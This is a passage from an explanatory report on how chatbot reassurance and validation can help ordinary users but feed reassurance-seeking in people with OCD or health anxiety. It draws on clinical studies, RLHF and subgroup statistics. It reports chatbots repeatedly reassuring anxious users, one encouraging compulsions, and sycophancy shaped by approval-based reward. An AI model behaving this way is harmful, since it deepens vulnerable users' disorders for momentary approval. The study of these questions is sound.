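# When the Same Assistant Behavior Helps One User and Harms Another

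## What it means for a behavior's value to depend on the user

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to treat everyone kindly, but the same reassuring answer can affect two people differently. Suppose two people each write, "Tell me this mole isn't cancer." One noticed the mole this morning and is mildly worried. The other has sent the same message forty times today. Both moles are harmless, and the assistant accurately tells both people that it sounds like an ordinary mole and that a doctor should look at it if it changes. The first person feels better and gets on with the day. The second feels better for a few minutes and then asks again.

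Some real people resemble the second sender. The NHS's *Health anxiety* page describes a condition in which worry about illness takes over a person's life, and lists "always asking people for reassurance" among its signs. It advises people to note how often they ask and gradually to ask less. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) describes such asking as common both in health anxiety and in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive a person to repeated acts that relieve the distress. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health* defines excessive reassurance seeking as asking for information the person already has.

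*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), in which a user examines their own three years of reliance on ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes a case much like that of the mole. In one episode, the user measured their blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour. ChatGPT first explained that a reading of 150/90 was not by itself an emergency. As more readings came in, it advised against measuring again just to see the number fall, and eventually told the user to stop.

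### Definitions

A *disposition* is a stable tendency that a model (the trained network behind an assistant) acquires in training, such as a tendency to reassure anxious users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) note in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that developers increasingly use "character training" for techniques that shape how a model responds rather than what information it provides. A doctor who reassures a patient decides to do so for that patient, whereas a model's disposition to reassure operates in every conversation it has.

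*User state* means any condition, lasting (such as OCD) or temporary (such as a sleepless night), that changes how a response affects the user. A trait that doesn't change the response's effect does not count, even if it matters a great deal to the user.

*Reassurance* means telling someone that a feared thing is not so or will not happen. *Validation* means telling someone that their feeling, belief or action is understandable or right, and it matters which of the three is being validated. "Anyone would be nervous about a new mole" validates a feeling. "You're right, that does look dangerous" validates a belief that reassurance would contradict. "It was sensible to photograph it every hour" validates an action. Therapists use the word more narrowly, to mean conveying that a person's responses make sense in their situation, as *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues,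 2022) explains. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* explicitly separates validation from agreement or approval. An assistant can easily slip from the therapist's sense into the wider one.

*Warmth* is a caring, friendly manner that signals good intentions. It can accompany any content, including a refusal to answer the mole question a forty-first time, but researchers often combine it with other behaviors. When Ibrahim and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to be warmer, for example, their instructions also asked for "sincere reassurance" and for validation of the user's feelings. Such an experiment cannot by itself show which of these behaviors caused any effect.

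*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what truth or the user's interest supports, though researchers have not settled on one definition. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes the common core as adapting output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5), from genuine agreement with a true claim and from exaggerated praise. An older description by Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), concerns the user's interest over time rather than truth. Sycophants, in this description, do whatever makes a person happy in the short term, "regardless of long-term consequences." The mole example shows why the definition needs to cover both truth and the user's interest. The fortieth reassurance is true,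 so it will pass a test for factual errors whether or not it serves the second sender's interest.

That question depends on the idea of a *maintenance factor*, something that keeps a disorder going, whatever first caused it. *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* (Macneil, Hasty and colleagues, 2012) calls these "perpetuating factors" and distinguishes them from predisposing factors, which put a person at risk, and precipitating factors, which come just before the onset. For the second sender, a childhood around illness might be a predisposing factor, a friend's diagnosis a precipitating one, and the asking a perpetuating one. A self-help guide from CNTW NHS, an English mental health service, includes asking for reassurance in the vicious cycle that keeps health anxiety going. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies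 the same account to chatbots and OCD: the answer brings brief relief, which rewards the asking, so the user asks again.

### How human judgments shape an assistant

An assistant's dispositions come partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to give preferred answers higher scores. The developer then adjusts the assistant toward answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. Lambert (2025), in a book with the same title, points out that this is now one part of post-training, the longer process that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

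The judges supply *approval*, meaning what a person prefers or rates highly at the moment of reading. *Welfare* is how well off the user is afterwards, including weeks or months later. For the first sender of the mole request, the two probably coincide. The second sender may well approve of the forty-first answer as much as the first sender does. In the standard setup, the reward model scores a response using only the text of the prompt and the response, so if the prompt leaves out the forty earlier requests, the same answer gets the same score for both senders.

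### The same effect, a different size, or a reversal

One alternative to reassurance is a friendly answer that declines to give another verdict on the mole and suggests leaving the question alone until a doctor's appointment. Reassurance might be better than this alternative by the same amount for everyone, better for everyone but by different amounts, or better for some people and worse for others. Only the last case is a *reversal*, so a benefit that shrinks to nearly nothing for some people doesn't count as one.

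Medical statisticians make the same distinction. They call an interaction quantitative when a treatment's benefit differs between groups only in size. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, which a large meta-analysis found helped patients whether or not their tumors had estrogen receptors, but helped those with receptors more. An interaction is qualitative when treatment A is better than B for some patients and B is better than A for others, which is how the paper on the *Quint* software defines the term. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* uses the term more loosely, to include a treatment that helps one group and is ineffective in another. This report uses the stricter definition, which excludes that case.

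Differences in the size of an effect are common, and they partly depend on how the effect is measured. A drug that halves everyone's risk of death saves ten people in a hundred where the risk was 20%, but one in a hundred where it was 2%. If a drug instead lowered deaths in one group and raised them in another, that reversal would appear in both the proportions and the counts. The best response changes with the user only when there is a reversal. If reassurance is better than the alternative for everyone, even by different amounts, an assistant can reassure everyone and gains nothing, for this choice, from finding out who is asking.

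An invented example makes this concrete. Let the alternative be worth 0 to every user, and let reassurance be worth +1 to an ordinary user and −15 to a vulnerable one:

| | Ordinary user | Vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | +1 | −15 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0 |

Suppose reassurance gives an ordinary user 1 unit of benefit and a vulnerable user 15 units of harm. These numbers are not measurements, and putting a moment's relief and a worsening disorder on a common scale is itself a judgment. If 2 of 100 users are vulnerable, reassuring all 100 produces 98 units of benefit and 30 of harm, a mean of +0.68 per user. If 10 are vulnerable, the benefit is 90 and the harm 150, and the mean is −0.6. For a vulnerable share *p*, the mean is (1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 1 − 16*p*, which is zero when *p* is 1/16, or 6.25%. Below that share, reassuring everyone is better on average than reassuring no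 one, although each vulnerable user still loses 15 units. Reassuring no one is better on average once the share exceeds 6.25%, but ordinary users then miss out on the benefit.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, and would be 25% if the harm were −3 instead of −15. The share of vulnerable users also varies with who is asking. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, gives the lifetime prevalence of OCD in the United States as 2.3%. *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms* gives an estimate of 6.7% for hypochondria (an older name for health anxiety) in the general population, but found symptoms of it in 25.5% of the German users of online health services who took its survey. The researchers advertised mainly on health information websites, which anxious people visit more often, and this probably inflated the figure. But an assistant that answers questions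 about moles attracts similar users, so the share of vulnerable people in the general population may badly understate their share among those who send the request.

### What would demonstrate a reversal

A convincing trial would test reassurance in both ordinary users and vulnerable ones, such as people with OCD. Within each group, researchers would randomly assign people to receive either reassurance or the alternative. They would then measure an outcome in the users themselves for long enough that the initial relief could fade. In a reversal, reassurance would lead to better outcomes than the alternative for ordinary users and worse outcomes for vulnerable ones. This result would show that reassurance harmed the vulnerable users, though it might not show which feature of that group was responsible, because researchers can't assign OCD at random.

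Much of the suggestive evidence lacks random assignment. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health answers from chatbots, summarizes a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt more relief. This looks like a reversal, but the study did not assign people to check their symptoms, and anxious people may search on worse days, read more alarming pages or stay online longer.

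A similar doubt applies to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people who had used chatbots for emotional support. Participants reported whether a chatbot had ever normalized a harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking with others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share who said yes was 44.1% among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with such thoughts, and 90.5% among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. These differences are large and worrying, but they concern how often people reported bad chatbot behavior, so they cannot show that the same behavior helped some people and hurt others.

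Other studies hold the behavior fixed but have no human participants. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the same health and financial advice twice, once without information about the user and once with a user profile. For highly vulnerable profiles, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). This is *judged safety*, a rating of a response by an expert or a model. It is a reasonable way to find concerning responses, but it does not measure their effect on an actual person. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise used simulated users and a model as judge.

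Whether a behavior helps or harms a user can depend on when its effect is measured, and this is the easiest condition to neglect. Kuo and colleagues ran an experiment on 126 students, who listened to a script about rejection and then read on a screen that 90% of others had reported the same emotion. Students with more difficulty managing their emotions showed a larger rise in positive feeling when the message validated shame or sadness, and a smaller rise when it validated fear. So the size of the effect depended on the person. But the experiment measured the effect only during the ten seconds that the message was on screen. If reassurance prolongs the problem it relieves, a measurement that early would record the relief and miss the harm, and a behavior that helps some users but harms others would appear to help everyone.

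Even a good randomized trial can mislead when researchers divide its participants into subgroups. Peto (2011) describes an example from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in some 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Over one month, 804 patients died of vascular causes with aspirin and 1,016 without it, in groups of nearly equal size, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The analysts then sorted the patients by star sign. Among those born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without, so the drug seemed to do nothing for them. Nobody believes that star signs change how aspirin works. The analysts made the comparison to show that many published subgroup results have no better statistical support.

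*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 379 large cancer trials with subgroup analyses, which made 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different patients. On a standard credibility scale, 94 of the claims rated low or very low, 7 moderate and none high. The typical trial tested nine subgroup effects, and only one of the 379 corrected for multiple tests. If there are no real differences, nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

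A trial can also easily miss a reversal that exists, because the usual statistical tests for qualitative interactions are not very powerful, according to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*. For most cases, Peto advises treating every subgroup according to the overall result and giving little weight to the individual subgroup results. He makes a partial exception when there were good reasons beforehand to expect a difference and the researchers specified a single comparison, and its direction, in the protocol. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* includes both requirements among its eleven credibility criteria, along with whether chance could explain the difference and whether the difference is consistent across studies. Reassurance is a good candidate for the exception because the clinical account of OCD explained which group should be worse off, and why,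 before people could seek reassurance from chatbots.

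## Reassurance for ordinary worry and for obsessive-compulsive disorder

Clinicians describe reassurance in OCD as one stage of a repeating cycle. JMIR's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use* presents a clinical case that resembles that of the second user who sent the mole message. Ashton B., 17, has OCD with a fear of developing skin cancer. He often inspects his skin and repeatedly asks for reassurance about his health.

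### How reassurance can keep a doubt alive

Suppose Ashton notices a mole and wonders whether it is cancer. The doubt makes him anxious, so he asks his mother, who says the mole looks the same as last month. His anxiety drops, which rewards the asking. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. An hour later the doubt returns, perhaps in a new form (was the light good enough for her to see?), and he asks again because asking relieved his anxiety last time.

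Each round also keeps him from learning that he can get through an afternoon without knowing for sure. If he had left the question alone, his anxiety would probably have faded by itself. A person who always escapes anxiety cannot get used to it or test the belief behind it, as Palardy, El-Baalbaki and colleagues (2018) explain in *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*.

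The psychologists Salkovskis and Rachman treat asking for reassurance as a *safety behavior*, something a person does to ward off a feared event (summarized in Haciomeroglu, 2020, *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*). Washing and checking locks are other examples. Asking resembles checking, but it involves a second person, who then shares the responsibility if something goes wrong.

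One woman with OCD told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that when she wasn't sure she had turned off the bathroom taps, she would pretend one of them was working strangely so that someone would come and look. She then walked away without having been told anything about the taps, knowing that the other person had looked at them last and that "it's not my fault." Seven of the ten participants with OCD linked their asking for reassurance to avoiding responsibility, compared with two of the ten with health anxiety. Six of those with OCD said they wanted certainty, a motive no one in the health anxiety group mentioned.

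Information usually eases ordinary worry. The first sender of the mole message didn't know whether the mole looked suspicious, and now has a reasonable answer. A person who needs certainty, or needs someone else to be responsible, can have the same answer and still want to ask again.

All ten participants with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, while only half of those with health anxiety did. Both groups said the doubts soon came back. One participant with health anxiety would leave the doctor's room and immediately think of something else she should have asked. The interviews are good evidence of what this cycle feels like, but they cannot show that reassurance makes OCD worse, because the researchers interviewed only 20 people, all of whom already sought reassurance excessively.

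People with OCD also differ from everyone else by degree. Haciomeroglu gave questionnaires to 53 patients with OCD and 591 university students and staff. One scale scored how many times people seek the same reassurance, with 1 meaning once, 2 meaning two or three times, and 3 meaning four to six times. The patients averaged 2.44 and the others 1.74, but the groups overlapped a good deal, and many people without OCD ask more than once.

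The main psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, is meant to reverse the cycle. Patients face whatever sets off the doubt and refrain from the compulsion that would relieve it. *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026), a psychologist's article for the International OCD Foundation, suggests that people who feel the urge to ask set a timer, starting with five minutes and gradually waiting longer, and meet the doubt with "maybe that will happen, maybe not." The treatment's success fits the account of the cycle but does not isolate the effect of reassurance, because the treatment targets a patient's compulsions generally.

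### A single reassurance, followed for a year

The best-known study of how long reassurance lasts is *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997). The researchers recruited 60 patients at a hospital in Pontefract, England, all with symptoms that had no known physical cause. Each had a gastroscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera on a flexible tube. The researchers excluded ten patients whose results ruled out reassurance. The same experienced consultant told each of the other 50 that there was nothing seriously wrong.

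The patients rated how worried they were about their health and how strongly they believed they had a serious illness. They gave these ratings just before the consultation, immediately after the reassurance, and again after 24 hours, a week, a month and a year. The researchers divided the patients into three groups of about equal size, using a health anxiety questionnaire they had completed a week before the consultation.

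Worry fell in all three groups immediately after the reassurance. In the groups with low and medium health anxiety, it was still lower a month later, though by one year most of the differences from the starting level were no longer statistically significant. In the group with high health anxiety, average worry returned to near its starting level within 24 hours and was still near that level a year later. Beliefs about illness followed the same pattern. Immediately after the reassurance, 49 of the 50 patients said they felt reassured, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the worry returned.

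The questionnaire also predicted later worry after the researchers allowed for general anxiety. The correlation was 0.45 at one week, 0.70 at one month and 0.30 at one year, although the one-year correlation was not statistically significant.

The most anxious patients lost the benefit of reassurance but ended up about where they had started, no worse. Lucock and colleagues thought this supported the idea that reassurance can reinforce health anxiety in some people, but it fits equally well with reassurance wearing off. The study had no comparison group without reassurance, so nobody knows how worried the anxious patients would otherwise have been. Some of the immediate relief may have come from finishing an unpleasant procedure. The researchers also warned that the sample was small and that they had chosen some analyses after seeing the results.

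The study also examined a single reassurance, whereas the clinical account concerns repeated reassurance. The first answer might not harm a person with OCD, but harm might build up over dozens of later ones. If so, following patients after one consultation was unlikely to detect it.

Lucock and colleagues also observed that seeing a patient's relief rewards the doctor for giving reassurance, but a hospital specialist who never meets the patient again does not see the worry return. People who rate an AI assistant's answers as they read them are in much the same position.

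Ordinary patients can stay reassured for longer if someone prepares them for a normal result. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes Petrie and colleagues' study of patients having tests for chest pain. Before the test, some patients discussed normal test results with someone, some received a pamphlet, and a control group received neither. After the test and the doctor's feedback, average reassurance scores were 42.0 in the discussion group, 39.2 in the pamphlet group and 35.8 in the control group. The difference remained a month later. These averages cover all the patients, so they do not show whether the most health-anxious ones also benefited.

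In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, researchers recorded how much reassurance doctors volunteered in a cancer patient's first consultation. More reassurance predicted a rise in the patient's general anxiety by the next appointment, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included other factors. The link also did not vary with the patient's level of health anxiety, although the gastroscopy study suggests it would. Doctors may volunteer more reassurance to patients who have more to fear, and this alone could produce the link.

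### When relatives give the reassurance

Most research on repeated reassurance in OCD concerns families. *Family accommodation* means changing one's own behavior to spare a relative distress from a disorder. A husband might wash his hands whenever his wife asks, wait in the car while she checks the stove, or tell her again that she didn't hit anyone on the drive home.

*Characteristics and predictors of family accommodation in Turkish individuals with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Kuru, Çelik Erden and colleagues, 2023) is a survey of 92 outpatients, all of whom reported some accommodation in the previous week. The most common kind was reassurance about obsessions, which 73% reported. Relatives may accommodate symptoms without believing that it helps. In earlier research that Kuru and colleagues cite, more than 80% of family members considered the obsessions and compulsions illogical, and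 66% didn't believe that accommodation could improve the symptoms.

Patients whose families accommodate more tend to have more severe OCD. Palardy and colleagues report two meta-analyses. One combined 14 studies and found a correlation of 0.35, and the other combined 41 and found 0.42. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in severity that accommodation statistically accounts for, which is about 12% in the first and 18% in the second.

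These correlations could reflect causation in either direction. Reassurance may worsen OCD, but a person with worse OCD also asks for more reassurance and is harder to refuse. Kuru and colleagues say the direction remains unclear because their study and earlier ones measured accommodation and severity at the same time. More elaborate statistics on such data don't establish the direction. In Palardy and colleagues' review, some research teams predicted severity from accommodation, others predicted accommodation from severity, and both succeeded.

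Some evidence suggests that severity at least partly drives accommodation. An updated meta-analysis, *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found that accommodation fell by 2.00 standard deviations when therapists treated only the patient, compared with 1.17 in therapy that focused on the family. The obvious explanation is that recovering patients ask for less accommodation. The meta-analysis also found that accommodation did not predict how much a patient's OCD changed during treatment.

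Following families over time helps somewhat to separate cause from effect. *Parental Accommodation Predicts Symptom Severity at Long-Term Follow-Up in Children* (Francazio, Flessner and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary study of children with OCD, measured accommodation first and severity later, so the later symptoms cannot have caused the earlier accommodation. However, a child who is more severely ill at the start may both receive more accommodation and stay ill for longer.

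A better test is to change what relatives do and see what happens to the patient. Kuru and colleagues cite an OCD trial by Thompson and colleagues in which a brief program for family members led to a greater reduction in patients' symptoms. Changes in relatives' accommodation explained a substantial part of the later differences in symptoms. Kuru and colleagues call the evidence for such programs preliminary.

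*Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2020) reports the most informative trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 124 anxious children aged 7 to 14 to one of two treatments. Sixty had cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT), a standard talking treatment, and their parents received no treatment. For the other 64, therapists saw only the parents, in a program called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions).

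Zilcha-Mano, Shimshoni and colleagues (2020) describe the program in *Parent-Child Agreement on Family Accommodation*, a further analysis of the same trial. Over 12 weekly sessions, the therapist and parents listed everything the parents did to accommodate the child's anxiety, chose which behaviors to change, and made a detailed plan for changing them. Parents of anxious children commonly let a frightened child sleep in their bed, speak for a shy child, or reassure a worried child repeatedly.

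The trial tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin the researchers considered acceptable. It was not, according to ratings from parents, children and independent evaluators. The evaluators didn't know which treatment a child had received. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*, a press release about the trial, reports significant improvement in 87.5% of the children in the SPACE group and 75.5% of those in the CBT group. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

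This is good evidence that changing other people's responses can treat a child's anxiety, since the therapists had no direct contact with the children in the SPACE group. It is weaker evidence about reassurance in particular, because parents also cut back on other behaviors and learned new ways of responding. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with time. Accommodation also fell in the CBT group, whose parents received no guidance about it, which again suggests that children who are getting better ask for less of it.

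Zilcha-Mano and colleagues tried to establish the direction of the effect by using accommodation at one point in the trial to predict anxiety at the next. They had usable data from 104 pairs of mothers and children, who often give different accounts of how much the mother accommodates. How closely a pair agreed predicted the child's later anxiety, but the pattern differed between SPACE and CBT, so the analysis doesn't show one simple effect of accommodation.

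All the children in the trial had a primary anxiety disorder, so it did not test SPACE in children whose main problem was OCD. At most, it shows that less accommodation is good for anxious children. A reversal would also require that reassurance is good for ordinary children. This is plausible, but the trial did not test what happens when parents of ordinary children stop reassuring them.

Clinicians have begun to use SPACE for OCD as well. *Tele-SPACE* reports on 50 mothers who attended the program in groups by video and whose children had an anxiety disorder, OCD or both. Afterwards, the mothers reported fewer anxiety symptoms in their children and less accommodation, but the study had no comparison group. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a planned study of OCD alone, with measurements several times a week to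 show when each child's symptoms change.

### Support as an alternative to reassurance

A relative who stops giving reassurance still has to say something, so Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance from support. People seek reassurance to feel more certain that they are safe from harm, and support to get encouragement, confidence or help in coping with distress.

If Ashton asks about his mole for the tenth time that evening, a reassuring reply would be, "I've just looked again, and it's only a mole. You don't have cancer." A supportive reply would be, "I can see how frightened you are. You've got through this feeling before and I think you can do it tonight. Come and help me with dinner." The second reply validates his fear without addressing whether he has cancer. Parents in SPACE similarly learn to acknowledge the child's anxiety and express confidence that the child can cope.

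Support can easily become reassurance. "You'll be fine" could mean that Ashton will cope or that he doesn't have cancer, and he will probably hear the second. Support also can't replace medical information. If his mole has changed since a doctor last saw it, he has a new question and should get an answer.

People with OCD may welcome support but not want it at the moment of doubt. Most participants with OCD in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's study could describe times when they had sought support. They found it helpful and said that other people gave it gladly, but they associated it more with low mood and hopelessness than with anxiety. Seven of the ten participants with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking support for their problem, and five of those seven could not tell support apart from reassurance.

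Refusing reassurance without offering anything else can go badly. Participants with OCD described feeling angry, frustrated and abandoned when someone refused, and most said they kept asking or found another person to ask. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare refusal to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. They suggest helping patients move from seeking reassurance to seeking support. This proposal is sensible, but it rests on interviews with patients, not on a trial comparing the two kinds of reply.

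A study by Salkovskis and Kobori found that people with OCD felt better after receiving reassurance than after not receiving it, although the benefit diminished with time. A user with OCD might therefore prefer the reassuring reply to the supportive one, even if the supportive one would leave them better off a month later.

### When a chatbot gives the reassurance

People were seeking reassurance online long before they could ask a chatbot. Karr summarizes two studies by Parsons and colleagues. The first, from 2022, suggested that people may seek reassurance online about as often as from other people. The second, from 2025, examined why they choose one or the other. In that study, according to OCD.app, a website about the disorder, 62 people with OCD and 58 without it imagined a feared situation, chose whether they would rather get reassurance from a person or from the internet, and explained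 their choice.

Participants who chose a person mostly wanted emotional support or an answer tailored to them. Those who chose the internet mainly wanted to avoid shame or judgment, and the participants with OCD were more likely to fear what would happen if they revealed their worry to someone. This fear makes sense because obsessions are often about things that are hard to admit. A mother who has an unwanted thought of hurting her baby may not dare to tell her husband, but she can type it into a search box. The study did not test how the reassurance affected anyone's symptoms.

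A chatbot combines features that these participants had to choose between, because it gives a personal and friendly answer without another person who might judge the question. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, a letter by two psychiatrists in Dublin (Friars and Flynn, 2025), argues that a relative has limited patience, whereas a chatbot is available all day and night and stays courteous. It gives none of the social signals that normally mean "enough is enough." Its answers also change slightly with the wording of the question, so a person whose doubt returns in a new form can get an answer to that form. Friars and Flynn worry that cycles of reassurance-seeking that would once have ended by themselves may now continue. Their letter contains no new data.

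Earlier research on people supports the point about social signals. Haciomeroglu cites a study by Parrish and Radomsky, who found that fear of embarrassment, or of making the other person angry or frustrated, could lead people to stop asking for reassurance. This fear is unpleasant, but it may be one of the few limits on the cycle, and a chatbot that never gets annoyed removes it.

Online forums, like chatbots, let people seek reassurance again and again. Sun, Pittenger and Ching studied a Reddit forum for OCD with more than 180,000 users and 100 to 200 new posts a day. Members support one another there, but they also seek and give reassurance. The internet had made it easier to keep asking before chatbots arrived, and chatbots may have made it easier still.

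What a chatbot says can also matter, even the first time a user asks for reassurance. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, warns that chatbots handle obsessions about harm, sex and identity particularly badly. A chatbot tends to respond as if the user doesn't have OCD and say that such thoughts are normal. This is probably the right thing to tell most people, and hearing it once may be enough, but a person with OCD may come back repeatedly to hear that the thought is still normal.

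The most detailed evidence about actual users comes from Barkhuff, who analyzed 100 posts about AI from an OCD forum on Reddit. In 31 of them, people described using AI as part of a compulsion, such as asking it for reassurance, confessing things to it, or having it make decisions for them. One 23-year-old had asked ChatGPT what to study and even what to do in old age. Barkhuff reworded all the posts to protect the writers' privacy, so the quotations are paraphrases.

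Several posters used a chatbot to spare the people around them. The 23-year-old would otherwise have asked their parents constantly. Another poster thought their friends believed they had recovered, "since I stopped annoying them," but they were sending the same worries to ChatGPT. A family might accommodate much less and appear to have made progress while the person asks for reassurance as often as ever. A correlation between accommodation and severity would not show this practical danger.

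Other posts suggest how the chatbot's answers keep people asking for reassurance. One person said that a Google search also reassured them, but that ChatGPT went into the specifics of their worry and using it felt like an addiction. Another didn't set out to use AI, but the automatic AI answer at the top of a search page would give them a new obsession, and they would then ask for reassurance about that.

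The posters disagreed about whether this was harmful. One wrote that asking AI for reassurance always got them out of an OCD spiral, while another had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT and wondered whether it was the cause. Both reports fit the clinical account, which predicts relief at first and more anxiety later, so neither does much to test it. Someone in the middle of the cycle cannot easily judge its long-term effect.

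Chatbots sometimes refuse to keep giving reassurance. One of Barkhuff's posters repeatedly asked ChatGPT for reassurance until one day it stopped answering those questions entirely and kept refusing. Another poster reported the opposite, a chatbot that encouraged them to carry out their compulsions. The first report doesn't show whether refusing helps. Most of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's participants responded to a refusal by asking again or asking someone else, and it is easier to open a new chat than to find another relative to ask.

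Barkhuff concludes that today's chatbots harm people with OCD, which is a stronger claim than the posts can support. She searched the forum for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and took the posts that Reddit ranked as most relevant, so her sample cannot show how common the problem is. She coded the posts alone, relied on the posters' own reports of their diagnoses, and did not measure their symptoms. She calls the study exploratory and recommends further research.

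Therapists have noticed the same pattern in their clinics. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs the OCD clinic at Stanford, told Crisis Now that over the previous six to ten months it had become more evident that general-purpose chatbots may be reinforcing patients' existing anxious tendencies. He gave reassurance seeking as a common example. Karr writes that chatbots keep reassuring users when a skilled therapist would see that more reassurance was harmful. These clinicians know the disorder well, but their accounts may underrepresent people whom a chatbot has calmed, since those people have little reason to visit an OCD clinic.

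Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* describes a similar loop in its author's own life. She is a therapist who helps people stop seeking reassurance, but as a parent she began asking AI about her son's safety and found that the questions were reinforcing her anxiety. Her account suggests that people without a diagnosis can get into the cycle too, even when they understand it.

No published study appears to have tracked symptoms over time in people with OCD who use chatbots. Smith is recruiting people for a survey, described in *OCD, Suicide, AI*, to find out whether those with OCD use AI for reassurance and whether this use is associated with more severe symptoms and poorer daily functioning. If it is, researchers will still have to work out whether the reassurance worsens symptoms or people with more severe OCD simply ask for more of it, the same question they face with family accommodation.

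## Praise, self-affirmation and debriefing in people who differ at the start

None of the reassurance studies included people with and without a disorder and randomly assigned them to repeated reassurance or an alternative. Studies of other well-meant behaviors have come closer to this design. Psychologists have had students repeat kind words about themselves, encouraged trauma survivors to talk through their emotions, and praised children lavishly, each time comparing the effect on people who were more and less vulnerable beforehand.

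### Repeating "I'm a lovable person"

Self-help books often advise readers to repeat positive statements about themselves. In *Positive self-statements*, Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009) tested whether doing so could hurt people with low self-esteem.

National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking* describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 68 students, half with high self-esteem and half with low. All the students spent four minutes writing down whatever they thought or felt. Half of each group also said "I am a lovable person" to themselves every 15 seconds, at the sound of a doorbell. The researchers then measured mood indirectly, with questions such as how likely a 30-year-old is to have a happy romance, since people in a good mood tend to answer more optimistically. The students also described themselves by choosing between adjectives such as "valuable" and "useless."

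Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated the statement felt worse than those who did not. Among students with high self-esteem, those who repeated it felt slightly better, so the effect was a strict reversal.

One explanation is that the statement contradicts the person's self-image. People tend to reject a claim that is too far from what they believe, and may then hold their original view more firmly. The students' notes fit this explanation. Students with high self-esteem mostly wrote thoughts that confirmed the statement, while students with low self-esteem contradicted it as often as they confirmed it.

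A further experiment, with 116 students, suggested that the instruction to be positive adds to the problem. Some students considered only ways in which they were lovable, while others also considered ways in which they were not. Students with low self-esteem felt worse when they had to focus only on the positive. Neuroskeptic (2009) explains in *Does Self-Help Harm?* that a person who tries to think of being lovable but keeps thinking the opposite may conclude, "I must not be very lovable." Allowing both kinds of thought removes that sense of failure.

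Students' opinions of the practice were a poor guide to these effects. In a survey of 249 students, even those with low self-esteem thought on average that positive statements helped them, although they were more likely than other students to say that the statements sometimes made them feel worse.

The students in these experiments were talking to themselves, and hearing "you're lovable" from someone else, or from an AI assistant, could work differently. Neuroskeptic adds that a person who takes up affirmations from a book also feels that they are doing something about their life, which might help even if the words do not.

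A more serious problem is that the result failed to replicate. In *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, Flynn and Bordieri (2020) randomly assigned about 225 people to repeat a positive affirmation or not. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ in mood or in how they felt about themselves, and this did not depend on their usual self-esteem. A second study, of 237 people, compared affirmations with writing about personal values and found no differences in mood, self-esteem or whether participants completed a goal they had set. This is a less direct test, because both groups did an exercise that might have helped them.

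### Why interactions are hard to replicate

An interaction is a difference between two effects, which makes it much harder to measure than either effect alone. Suppose a trial has just enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of a certain size. If researchers split the participants in half, they estimate each half's effect from half as many people, which doubles the variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes four times as many participants. With the original number, the chance of detecting it is only about 29%.

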